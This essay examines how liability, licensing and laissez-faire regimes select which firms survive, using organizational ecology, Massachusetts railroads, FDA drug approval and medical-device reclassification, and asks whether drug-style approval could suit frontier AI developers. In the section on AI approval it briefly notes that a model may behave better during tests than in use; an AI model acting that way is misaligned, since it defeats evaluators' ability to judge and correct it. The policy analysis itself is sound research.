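# Which Kinds of AI Developers Different Regulatory Regimes Select For

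## How a rule changes which firms exist

A regulatory regime is the set of rules that determine who may enter an industry, what the firms in it must do, and who pays when their products cause harm. It can change an industry through adaptation, in which existing firms change their conduct, for example by hiring safety staff, running more tests or withdrawing a product. It can also change an industry through selection, in which some kinds of firm enter, grow, shrink or close more often than others, so that the industry changes even if no single firm does. Adaptation and selection can have opposite effects. A costly rule may make every surviving firm more careful and still make the industry less safe if it drives out the most careful firms.

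Only a few companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A rule that keeps out one entrant or closes one developer can therefore change the character of the whole industry. In December 2026, the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind.

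### Three regimes and their mixtures

Under a liability regime, a firm may act without permission but must pay for the harm it causes. Under a licensing regime, a firm or product needs official approval before it may operate or be sold. Under laissez-faire, there are few binding rules specific to the industry, so customers, investors and reputation mostly determine which firms exist. Laissez-faire is a matter of degree, because general law on contracts, fraud and competition still applies.

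The regimes impose costs at different times, which affects which firms can bear them. A licence applicant spends money before it earns any, so licensing should favour firms whose investors can wait. Liability costs little until something goes wrong, so entry stays cheap. Liability best deters firms with a lot to lose. A judgment-proof firm, one unable to pay for the harm it might cause, has less reason to be careful. Under laissez-faire, a careless firm loses customers or investors only if they notice the carelessness and mind it.

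Few regimes use only one kind of rule. A company may need approval to sell a product and still face lawsuits over it. To operate, firms may need financial assurance, meaning a bond, insurance policy or reserve that guarantees money for future damages. If they use insurance, the insurer has a say in who may operate. Some rules apply only above a size threshold, set by revenue, assets or computing power. A legally voluntary review amounts to licensing in practice if firms believe they cannot safely skip it.

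### Organizational ecology and structural inertia

Organizational ecology is the study of how populations of organizations change through founding, growth and failure. It took shape in 1977, when *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, by the sociologists Hannan and Freeman, proposed an alternative to the dominant view that organizations last by adapting to their surroundings. Hannan and Freeman thought the pressures against change inside organizations were strong enough to warrant separate models of competition and selection. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, Singh and Lumsden's 1990 review of the research that followed, describes the theory in its classical form. Organizations resist change after founding, so populations change mostly because some organizations appear and others dissolve.

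This resistance is called structural inertia. It concerns an organization's core features, which Hannan and Freeman listed in 1984 as its stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. They accepted that organizations change, sometimes radically, but argued that selection favours inert ones. They reasoned that modern societies favour organizations that are reliable and accountable. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of a care provider that can demonstrate that its doctors kept to accepted forms of treatment. To be reliable and accountable, an organization needs a structure that it can reproduce from day to day, which it gets by formalizing its goals and standardizing its routines. Formal goals and standard routines are hard to alter, so the organizations that society favours also tend to be inert.

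New organizations fail more often than old ones, which ecologists call the liability of newness. People in a new firm are still learning their roles and how to work together, and the firm must persuade customers to leave rivals they already know. Requiring documented procedures may be good for safety, but it also favors incumbents, which have had time to develop them.

Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organizations keep features from the period in which they were founded. A reprint of the essay, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), uses the building trade as its example. Specialized craftsmen, subcontractors, craft unions and a contract between builder and customer came together in European cities before the industrial revolution. This arrangement needed dense settlement, enforceable contracts and workers free to move between employers. It has lasted partly because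 it suits building and partly because of tradition and vested interests. If Stinchcombe was right, firms founded under a regulatory regime can keep the habits it rewarded even after it is repealed.

Later research supports part of this. Singh and Lumsden concluded that there is strong evidence that conditions at founding affect an organization's chances of survival, often long afterwards. For instance, a firm that starts in a crowded market may never have the spare resources to build sound routines, or it may settle in a marginal niche and stay there.

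### How the number of firms affects founding and failure

Crowding also affects how many firms start. Ecologists call the number of organizations in a population its density. When a type of organization is new, they expect higher density to increase foundings and reduce failures, because each additional organization makes the type more familiar to investors, customers and officials, and trains people who can go on to start another. As numbers grow further, they expect the opposite effect, because organizations compete for the same money, staff and customers.

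Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the prediction for foundings on American national labour unions. They collected the histories of 633 unions and picked out 479 cases, from 1836 to 1985, in which a group of workers created a national union, leaving aside mergers and breakaways. Their basic model was:

founding rate = N^α × exp(βN² + effects of other conditions)

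Here N is the number of existing unions, and the theory requires α to be positive and β negative. The founding rate rises with N while the first factor dominates, then falls towards zero as the second takes over. It peaks at N = √(−α/2β), where its derivative is zero. The models that fitted the data best had this rise and fall. Hannan and Freeman also found that the growth of industrial unions held down the founding of craft unions, so one kind of organization can limit the founding of another without any rule to that effect. The number of craft unions had no effect on the founding of industrial ones.

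The number of unions levelled off about forty years before union membership began to grow rapidly. The number of organizations and the size of their activity can change separately, and a rule can affect one without affecting the other.

However, counting firms gives a giant and a newcomer equal weight as competitors. Singh and Lumsden report that in the early American telephone industry, the predicted curve disappeared when researchers also accounted for each company's size. The number of firms alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard entry will be in an industry with a handful of very large firms.

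### Massachusetts railroads, 1825 to 1922

Density theory gives government a minor role. *How Policy Shapes Competition* (Dobbin and Dowd 1997) makes it central in a study of railroad foundings in Massachusetts over nearly a century. Massachusetts is a useful case because its railroads operated under three successive policies. *The Market That Antitrust Built* (Dobbin and Dowd 2000) reports 318 foundings and 167 acquisitions, with as many as 80 railroads operating at once. *Origins of the myth of neo-liberalism* (Dowd and Dobbin) dates the three policy regimes and describes their effects on foundings and acquisitions.

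| Regime | Years | Foundings | Acquisitions | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public capitalization | 1825–1870 | Raised | Limited | Public money gave founders more to build with |
| Pro-cartel | 1871–1897 | Raised | Limited | Price agreements shielded newcomers from incumbents |
| Antitrust | After 1897 | Almost ended | Rose sharply | Price competition made entry less attractive and merger more so |

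In the first regime, state and local governments bought railroad stock and guaranteed railroad bonds because they wanted the trade a line would bring, and they cared less whether the line itself made a profit. *Railroads* (Dobbin 1995) gives estimates of the public share of American construction costs before the Civil War that range from a quarter to a half. Massachusetts granted three railroad charters in the 1820s, thirty-four in the 1830s and seventy-eight in the 1840s. Forty-nine railroads failed there in the 1840s, many of them chartered companies that never raised enough money to open. Public money increased both the number of railroads founded and the number that failed. It also favoured railroads whose routes attracted local funding. The promoters of one New York line gathered promises of $5.7 million from fifty towns and built a zigzag route to connect them. The line served no major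 city and never found enough traffic.

A railroad costs a great deal to build but little to run for one more load, so two competing lines will cut their rates until they barely cover the cost of the trip. Cartels, in which companies agreed on prices, prevented this and allowed small lines to survive alongside large ones. The Massachusetts railroad commissioners encouraged companies to make these agreements openly. Congress passed laws against such collusion in 1887 and 1890, but the railroads fought them in court, and legal cartels ended only with a Supreme Court ruling in 1897. Federal law did not begin to regulate mergers until 1914, so companies that could no longer agree on prices bought one another instead. The policy's backers had attacked concentrated private power, but at first it led to consolidation.

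Dobbin and Dowd found the expected effects of the number of existing railroads and the other ecological variables only after they added policy to their model, because changes of regime had hidden the pattern. The variables that industrial economists would use showed no net effect. Counting firms without considering the rules in force is therefore misleading, and a change of rules acts on a population of firms that already has its own dynamics.

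The study is good evidence that rules shape which firms exist, but it covers only Massachusetts, where each regime occurred once, in a fixed order. The state already had more than 2,000 miles of track by 1865, so foundings would probably have slowed eventually under any policy. Dowd and Dobbin control for profitability, demand and other factors, and they argue that the regimes came from outside the industry, from customers who feared baronial power. That argument fits the first regime less well, since by Dobbin's own account public funding ended after promoters had defrauded many of the governments that paid them. However, Britain legalized cartels while the United States was outlawing them, so the economics of railroads did not determine the policy. The study also does not measure safety, and none of its regimes is a clear example of liability, licensing or laissez-faire.

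### Separating selection from adaptation

To carry the idea over to safety one needs a way to divide a change in an industry's average between the firms that stayed and the firms that came and went. Economists do this for productivity, and the same arithmetic works here. Let s be a firm's market share and q its safety, on a scale where higher is better. A subscript 0 marks the time before the rule and 1 the time after. The starting average is S0 = Σ s0·q0. The change in the average is then the sum of four terms:

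- survivors' improvement: Σ s0·Δq
- reallocation among survivors: Σ Δs·(q1 − S0)
- entrants: Σ s1·(q1 − S0)
- exiters: −Σ s0·(q0 − S0)

The formula can measure firms' safety relative to S0 because market shares sum to one both before and after the rule, so subtracting the same number from every firm's safety does not affect the total change. Subtracting S0 also gives entry and exit sensible signs, since the average rises when a firm with above-average safety enters or one with below-average safety exits.

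Suppose three firms, A, B and C, hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a market and have safety scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The average score, weighted by market share, is 0.40 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.64. After a new rule takes effect, C closes, B raises its score to 0.7, A grows to 60 per cent of the market, and a new firm, D, takes 10 per cent with a score of 0.7.

| Firm | Share before and after | Safety before and after | Term | Contribution |
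|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% → 60% | 0.8 → 0.8 | Reallocation: 0.10 × 0.16 | 0.016 |
| B | 30% → 30% | 0.6 → 0.7 | Improvement: 0.30 × 0.10 | 0.030 |
| C | 20% → none | 0.3 → none | Exit: 0.20 × 0.34 | 0.068 |
| D | none → 10% | none → 0.7 | Entry: 0.10 × 0.06 | 0.006 |

The average rises by 0.12, to 0.76. Adaptation accounts for only 0.03 of that increase, while C's exit accounts for 0.068, more than half. Someone who surveyed only A and B before and after the rule would see one firm unchanged and one slightly better, and would conclude that the rule had done little. Exit can also lower the average. If A had closed instead of C, its exit would have contributed −0.08.

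The arithmetic splits the change into parts but doesn't show what caused them. C might have closed for reasons unrelated to the rule. B might have improved because its managers watched C close, in which case some of the improvement counted as adaptation in the table was due to selection. And if one careless firm can cause a disaster that outweighs everything else, the safety of the worst firm matters more than the average. In the example, the worst firm's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.7.

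No industry publishes a single number for q, so accident rates, recalls and test results serve as proxies. These results depend on safety culture, the shared habits by which an organization notices, reports and acts on danger, including when doing so is expensive or slow. Outsiders rarely see these habits directly, and a firm can have a good record for years through luck.

### Fixed costs and concentration

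Some rules favour large firms, regardless of how safe they are, because they impose fixed compliance costs. These are costs that do not grow with the size of the firm, such as a legal department, an annual audit or a standard set of tests. Suppose they total $2 million a year. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $10 million, but 0.02 per cent for a firm with revenue of $10 billion. If both firms previously had a profit margin of 10 per cent, the small firm now loses $1 million a year, while the large firm's profit falls from $1 billion to $998 million. A firm that has not yet sold anything must raise the full $2 million from investors.

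Small organizations already fail more often than large ones. Singh and Lumsden's reasons include difficulty raising capital, tax rules that encourage owners to sell to larger companies, weaker appeal to employees who want long careers, and government regulation that burdens small firms more. A fixed compliance cost adds to this disadvantage. Favoring large firms in this way raises average safety only if they are also safer, which varies by industry. A size threshold can spare small firms the cost, but it also gives them a reason to stay just below the threshold.

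Selection by size usually increases concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. A common measure adds up the squares of the market shares, so ten equal firms score 0.1 and a monopoly scores 1. In the example above, concentration rises from 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 to 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46 as the industry becomes safer. Some concentrated markets still have room for newcomers. Ecologists have found markets in which a few large generalists compete for mainstream customers while small specialists do well by serving customers the generalists neglect.

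### The objection from adaptation

Selection matters less if firms adapt. If companies respond to a new rule by hiring engineers and rewriting their procedures, mostly the same firms will exist before and after it. Critics have raised this objection to organizational ecology since its early days, and Singh and Lumsden conceded that it had some merit.

The studies of inertia in their review have mixed results. As voluntary social service organizations aged, they changed core features such as their sponsor less often and peripheral ones such as their chief executive more often. Older health maintenance organizations, which provide prepaid medical care, took longer than younger ones to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status. But semiconductor companies moved further from their original strategies as they aged, and daycare centres went through two periods of frequent change.

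Singh and Lumsden also report that shifts in government policy, favourable or unfavourable, significantly raised the rate at which the voluntary organizations changed their own features. Policy therefore does cause adaptation in at least one of the populations studied. They also thought that selection probably plays a smaller part among giant corporations than among small organizations, although more than a hundred companies had left the Fortune 500 list of the largest American firms in the five years before they wrote. Since some frontier AI developers are very large, this is a reason not to expect too much from selection among them.

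While cartels were legal, railroad leaders advised companies to buy only connecting lines that were already failing. Dobbin and Dowd found that after 1897, railroads used surplus profits to buy rivals, and bought more as the industry grew more concentrated. Some managers had wanted to bankrupt competitors first and then buy what was left. But bankers held stock in many of the likely targets and threatened to withhold capital from any railroad that tried it, so amicable mergers became the usual approach. The ruling reduced the number of companies by changing how the survivors behaved, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

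How a rule changes safety depends largely on whether safety belongs to a firm's core or its periphery. A testing procedure is easy to add. Who can stop a launch, and whether staff report bad news, look more like goals and forms of authority, which change slowly and at some risk to the firm if inertia theory is right. A rule could then produce the testing procedure through adaptation, but the culture only through selection. This conjecture may hold in some industries and not in others, so each case below examines how much of the change came from firms that stayed and how much from firms that entered or left. The airline industry offers the most direct test of inertia itself.

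## Prescription drugs: approval before sale

Prescription drugs have been subject to licensing for most of a century. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. A 1962 law made approval much harder to get, and economists have compared the years before and after it to learn how licensing affects drug companies.

### What the 1962 amendments require

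The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 already required companies to show that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling it if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

Reform began as a campaign about prices. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings from 1959 because he believed that patients paid too much and that advertising misled them. Then came thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe, Canada and elsewhere gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe limb deformities in thousands of newborns. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it in the United States because the safety data were insufficient, but the company had already sent it to 1,200 American doctors. Congress passed Kefauver's revised bill unanimously in October 1962. It changed the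 1938 system in several ways:

- Companies must prove that a drug works, using well-controlled clinical studies by qualified experts.
- The FDA must approve a drug before sale. Its silence no longer counts as permission.
- Before testing a drug on people, companies must give the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the human ones.
- The FDA sets manufacturing standards, inspects factories and controls the advertising of prescription drugs.
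- The FDA had to go back over the drugs it had approved as safe since 1938 and check whether they worked.

New drugs still follow this route, which *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes step by step. The company tests the molecule on animals and then on people, first for toxicity in healthy volunteers (Phase I) and then for safety and effectiveness in patients (Phases II and III). It then sends the results to the FDA for review. After approval, the FDA can still ask for more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market. Most of the cost comes from the trials rather than the review. A small company's trial needs as many patients as a large company's, so trials are a fixed compliance cost on each drug.

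The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 novel drugs that the agency approved in 2025, 39 of them at the first attempt. Of the 46, 33 went through at least one programme for faster development or review. In the same year, the agency sent 19 refusal letters for novel drugs and received more than 3,000 applications to begin human trials.

### How much of the fall in new drugs was due to the law

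From 1957 to 1961, companies introduced 233 new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on compounds that nobody had marketed before. They introduced 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that.

In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman attributed the whole fall in new drugs after 1962 to the amendments. He estimated how the number of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, using measures such as prescriptions outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. He then used that estimate to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law, and treated the gap between the forecast and the actual number as the law's effect.

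Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that this model included only demand, so the gap would also include the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt, for example, argued that the discoveries of the 1950s had used up the easier research opportunities, and pointed out that new drugs had become rarer in England, France and Germany too. Stanley Lebergott argued that after thalidomide, doctors and companies would have avoided risky new drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly thought that advances in toxicology would have made testing more expensive under any law.

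The FDA at first responded that the number of important new drugs had not fallen. Grabowski and colleagues found little support for this. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales had fallen from 20 to 5.5 per cent. Peltzman had checked the judgments of hospitals and other expert bodies, which suggested that fewer than a tenth of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from the other causes. British companies worked with the same science, and thalidomide had harmed children in Britain directly, but Britain did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971. They measured research productivity as the number of new drugs a country's industry discovered and introduced at home per million inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending.

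| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, productivity had fallen about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. British productivity then more than halved in the early 1970s, when Britain tightened its own law, while American productivity fell by a quarter.

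Grabowski and colleagues also fitted a model, which for the years after 1960 was:

log(N/E) = a + bD − 0.15t

Here N is the number of new drugs, E is research spending about five years earlier, t is time in years, and D is 0 before the amendments and 1 afterwards. The 0.15 is the yearly rate of decline in Britain, which represents the effect of everything except the American law. The estimate of b was −0.85, which means that the amendments multiplied the research cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the model gave figures as low as 1.8. Regulation then accounts for more than a third of the rise in costs over the decade, a large effect but much smaller than Peltzman's.

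Britain is an imperfect control. It introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in America also had to satisfy the FDA. Both would lower British productivity and so make the American law's effect look smaller than it was. Grabowski and colleagues accepted this bias on purpose, to get a cautious estimate. A more serious problem is that they had British productivity figures for only two years before 1962, too few to tell whether productivity in the two countries had been following similar trends. Their figures also measure only the loss of new drugs and leave out the patients the law protected from bad ones.

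### Which companies bore the cost

Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, also used British trends as a control, but estimated the effect separately for American companies of different sizes, measured by research spending. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest companies had moderate losses, and the sales they gained from weaker competition apparently more than made up for them.

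A costly rule can therefore leave some firms better off, if it hurts their rivals more. This kind of pressure leads to selection by size. However, Thomas measured productivity and sales, so the study shows which firms the amendments weakened, but not how many closed or whether the firms that gained were any more careful than the ones that lost. Firms must also have adapted a great deal, because every company that went on launching new drugs had to run controlled trials, whatever it had done before.

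### Why approval might favour large firms

Large firms have an advantage partly because trials are expensive. But they have also received faster decisions from the FDA after applying, which the cost of trials doesn't explain.

According to the capture theory of regulation, firms use their political influence to turn regulation against competitors. Large firms do this best because they find it easier to organize. The economist George Stigler advised scholars to infer a policy's real purpose from its effects. By this reasoning, if large firms gain from a rule, they probably wanted it.

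The signalling explanation is that a regulator cannot observe a drug's quality directly, so it uses what it knows about the company as a clue. This does not require any political influence. Olson (1997) found that among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, companies with more research, more employees and more past applications had shorter waits for approval.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically that even a neutral regulator would favour established firms. The regulator in this model wants to protect its reputation for keeping the public safe. Approving a dangerous drug would damage that reputation, so it treats approval as a decision that it can reverse only at a cost. Meanwhile, it watches the harm observed in trials build up:

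X(t) = μt + σz(t)

Here μ is the drug's true danger and σz(t) is random noise with variance σ²t. The regulator approves the drug once the benefit of approval exceeds both the expected damage to its own reputation and the value of waiting for more information, which is highest when the regulator knows least.

A simpler rule than Carpenter's shows why familiarity helps. Suppose the regulator will approve an acceptable drug once the variance of its estimate of μ falls to 0.5, and σ² is 12 when time is measured in months. If its initial estimate has variance v, the regulator needs 12 × (1/0.5 − 1/v) months. That is 21 months for an unfamiliar company with v = 4, and 12 months for a company with v = 1 whose earlier drugs the regulator has studied.

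In Carpenter's model, a company familiar to the regulator can keep its advantage even with a safety record somewhat below the industry average, because the regulator has less left to learn about it. In the signalling explanation, by contrast, large firms get faster approval because their size suggests better products. If Carpenter is right, approval partly selects for companies that the regulator knows, whether or not they are careful.

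Two other features of the model help large firms. Patients campaign hardest for the first treatment for their disease, so early drugs get approval faster than later ones, even when the later ones are better. Large firms have the money to enter the market early. Delay also harms them less than it harms a start-up, which may not recover from a long wait for one product.

### Testing the explanations

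*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested these ideas on 766 new drugs submitted to the FDA from 1979 to 2000. Academic studies had usually left out unapproved drugs, and including them roughly doubled the coefficient on company size. After 15 months of review, the FDA had approved over 40 per cent of the drugs from the largest companies but only 15 per cent of those from small ones.

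Carpenter and colleagues then controlled for other facts about each company and drug to see how much of the size effect remained. The number of drugs that a company had submitted before accounted for about 30 per cent of it. Accounting for mergers raised the share due to familiarity to as much as 55 per cent, and adding early entry and pressure from patients brought the total explained to as much as 70 per cent. The evidence for early entry is weaker than for familiarity. Approval took about two months longer for the tenth drug for a disease than for the first, but this difference disappeared once they controlled for broad categories of disease.

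They found no consistent support for political clout:

- Foreign companies, which may not contribute directly to American election campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than American ones.
- Older companies waited longer than younger ones, although capture theory would predict the opposite.
- Most measures of lobbying had no effect once the model included past submissions.

The lobbying test is rough, because spending in 1997 and 1998 had to stand in for the whole period.

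Another possibility is that experienced companies write better applications. Carpenter and colleagues thought it more likely that the FDA was learning about the companies, partly because a company's age brought no advantage, but they did not consider this settled. More seriously, their data begin when a company submits a drug for approval, so they omit small companies that give up during human trials, which have traditionally taken more than half the time needed to reach the market. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledged that capture might operate at that stage. At least 30 per cent of the size advantage also remains unexplained.

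Still, the familiarity result is a problem for anyone who wants a licensing regime open to newcomers, because limits on lobbying would not remove an advantage that comes from the regulator's own experience.

### Start-ups that discover drugs and companies that buy them

In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees to help pay for its reviews. Before the fees, reviews took more than 29 months on average, according to *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a letter in favour of renewing the fees from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. Carpenter and colleagues found that larger companies had almost the same advantage before and after 1992, although the effect of past submissions halved.

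Small companies nevertheless originate a growing share of new drugs. The IQVIA Institute's *Expanding Options for Emerging Biopharma in the U.S.* (2025) tracks companies that spend less than $200 million a year on research and have revenues below $500 million. They originated 43.5 per cent of the new drugs launched worldwide from 2005 to 2009, and 65 per cent of those launched from 2020 to 2024. Excluding drugs launched only in China, the later figure is 58 per cent.

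Small companies are less dominant in bringing drugs to market, but their role there has also grown. They filed the FDA applications for 126 of the 273 new drugs launched in the United States from 2020 to 2024, or 46 per cent. This continued in 2025. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) reports that six of the seven approvals that December went to biotechnology and specialty companies, and that three of these companies were about to launch their first product in the United States.

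Many of these companies do not stay independent for long. Over the past decade, 176 small companies launched new drugs in the United States. Larger companies bought 58 of them and licensed the drug from another 21, while 69 kept their drug and continued to operate. The rest changed in other ways or failed. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), deals between drug companies rose in 2025, and those between Chinese and foreign companies reached a record.

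These figures and Thomas's finding can both be true. Thomas compared small companies with an estimate of how they would have done without the stricter law. No such estimate exists for today's start-ups, and there might be more start-ups if approval were cheaper. The science and the sources of funding have also changed since the 1960s. The IQVIA Institute now finds small companies more productive than large ones because their trials are simpler and faster, even though fewer of their drugs succeed.

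A division of labour explains part of the change. A start-up can now discover a molecule, test it for as long as its money lasts and then sell it to a company with more money and more experience of the FDA, instead of taking it to market itself. Small companies' share is higher in discovery than in filing, which fits this explanation, although the discovery figures cover the whole world and the filing figures only the United States. But small companies still file nearly half the applications themselves, so the division is far from complete. Licensing has left discovery open to newcomers, though many of those that succeed are bought by larger firms or become their suppliers. The figures also count only drugs that reached the market, so they leave out start-ups that ran out of money first.

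This arrangement may affect how much companies care about their reputation with the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug company earns most from its newest products, so it has good reason to behave well toward the agency that will review the next one. A start-up that has one molecule and plans to sell itself has less reason to think about the next application, though its buyer will probably examine the trial data closely.

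### Could AI models need approval like drugs?

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the psychologist Gary Marcus suggested an FDA-like regime for AI. Others have proposed licences for developing advanced models, releasing them or running large data centres. Carpenter and Ezell examined whether the drug model would work for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto, in which the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the veto depends on the results.

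To approve or block a product, a regulator must be able to define it. A molecule stays the same after approval, so the FDA can pool data from thousands of patients who took it. Someone can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, which can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one and whether evidence about one version applies to another.

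Approval before sale can also come too late for an AI model. A failed drug usually harms nobody because it is never sold, but a model can be dangerous before release because someone might steal it. A regulator might therefore have to approve the training itself.

AI models are also harder to test than drugs. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have established ways to measure how often and how badly. Nobody has a comparable list of the harms an advanced AI model might cause, let alone their probabilities. A model may also behave better during tests than in use.

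Finally, the regulator must be able to see what companies are doing. Hospitals, insurers and professional bodies make it difficult to test or sell a drug in secret. A developer could train a model without telling anyone, although large training runs use so much computing power that data centres could report them. Training methods that need less computing power would weaken this check, and so would development in countries with looser rules. Enforcement is imperfect even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

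Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk to be the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for frontier AI. But frontier AI has few developers, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an oligopoly, where a regulator can keep track of everyone. Carpenter's earlier argument about familiarity implies that approval would then help to preserve the oligopoly. A regulator that had reviewed ten models from one developer would know it well, while a new developer would probably wait longer. AI start-ups could sell their work to the established developers, as many drug start-ups do, but the same few companies would still decide what to release.

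Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug law developed over more than half a century. The 1906 law only let the government remove drugs already on the market. The government gained the power to reject new drugs as unsafe in 1938 and as ineffective in 1962. Lighter measures for AI, such as reporting requirements and voluntary government testing, could similarly teach regulators what to look for before they gain the power to reject AI systems. But the 1938 and 1962 laws each followed a crisis, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that a society might not recover from the worst AI disasters in time to learn from them.

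## Medical devices: approval relaxed, liability increased

The FDA also regulates medical devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers, but only the riskiest need the kind of approval that every new drug needs. The agency sometimes moves a type of device to a lower risk class, which makes it cheaper to bring to market and can make its manufacturer easier to sue. These moves provide the closest available comparison of licensing with liability, because the same product passes from one regime towards the other.

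### Three risk classes and the right to sue

Since 1976, the FDA has sorted devices into types, such as daily-wear soft contact lenses, and placed each type in one of three classes. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives the requirements and average costs:

| Class | Share of device types | Usual requirement before sale | Average FDA-related cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | 41% | Register the facility | Not estimated |
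| II (moderate risk) | 56% | Show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million |
| III (high risk) | 2% | Win approval with clinical evidence | $75 million |

The costs come from a 2010 survey in which 204 companies, most of them at an early stage, reported their own spending.

The 1976 law also forbids states from adding their own device requirements to the federal ones. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), a case about a burst balloon catheter, the Supreme Court held that this ban blocks many state-law suits over Class III devices. A jury that finds an FDA-approved design unsafe is in effect requiring a different one. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules.

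Class II devices have had less stable protection from lawsuits. Courts often blocked these suits until 1996, when the Supreme Court weakened the protection in Medtronic v. Lohr. It now mainly covers Class II devices for which the FDA has set specific rules, known as special controls. Class I devices have no such protection.

Moving a device from Class III to Class II therefore relaxes approval but leaves most of the legal protection in place, because the FDA usually sets special controls at the same time. Moving a device from Class II to Class I ends the review and removes any remaining protection.

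### What happened to entry, patents and prices

Rogers studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including soft contact lenses, digital mammography systems and spinal fusion implants. The study also covers a much larger number of simpler types, such as ventilator tubing and hospital beds, that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

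Rogers compared each set of reclassified device types with three other groups. The preferred group matched the reclassified types on outcomes such as patents or injuries over the previous five years. The second group treated similar conditions. For example, Rogers compared daily-wear contact lenses with extended-wear ones, which stayed in Class III. The third group contained types that the FDA reclassified only after the study period. The estimated effect is the change in outcomes for the reclassified types minus the change for the comparison group. Before reclassification, outcomes in the groups had followed similar trends.

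These results use the preferred group and are given per device type per year. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | III to II: before | Effect | II to I: before | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35* |
| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| First-time applicants to the FDA | 0.07 | +0.42 | No data | No data |
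| Established applicants new to the device type | 0.28 | +1.38 | No data | No data |
| Reported hospitalizations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89* | 0.21 | −0.43* |

After a device type moved to Class II, the number of first-time applicants rose by 600 per cent, but from almost nothing. The increase was 0.42 firms a year, or about one extra newcomer every two and a half years. Established device companies expanding into the type added three times as many applicants. In the patent data, however, most of the growth came from new firms.

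The moves helped inexperienced firms most. Applications rose by about 850 per cent among the quarter of firms with the least experience of FDA review, and by about 50 per cent among the most experienced quarter. Among publicly traded companies, the smallest third increased their patenting most. Rogers also checked whether large companies had set up subsidiaries to avoid lawsuits. Only one of 20 new spinal implant makers was a subsidiary, and other companies bought only two of them over the next 13 years. Licensing had kept out firms that could survive on their own, whereas many successful drug start-ups sell themselves to larger companies.

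Payments for procedures that used the devices did not change measurably after moves to Class II. After moves to Class I, they fell by 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, or about 27 per cent. (Rogers reads the logarithm directly as 32 per cent.)

### Did liability replace review?

Reported injuries rose after devices moved to Class II and fell after devices moved to Class I. The rise is too large to ignore, but it is uncertain, because hospitalizations increased significantly relative to only one of the three comparison groups, and greater use of the devices may explain it. Rogers allows for about one extra death a year per device type in a rough cost-benefit calculation.

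Rogers attributes the fall after moves to Class I to liability. Manufacturers that lost their legal defence had more to fear from an injury, so they took more care. If this is right, large firms should have improved most, because firms with too few assets to pay the largest claims can escape them through bankruptcy. Among large firms, the chance of filing a patent that mentioned safety rose by more than 150 per cent. Small firms responded less, and their serious injuries fell less. On this account, the gain in safety came from large firms adapting, while selection brought in smaller firms with weaker reasons to be careful. However, Rogers had asset data only for publicly traded companies, so the comparison leaves out the private start-ups for which bankruptcy matters most.

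In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 device types from Class II to Class I. Most had no special controls, so their makers were already exposed to lawsuits, and the move did not increase that exposure. Injuries and recalls did not change significantly, as the liability explanation predicts. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years, compared with a statistically insignificant rise of 14 per cent over the same period after the earlier moves. Liability may therefore have limited the entry of new firms as well as injuries.

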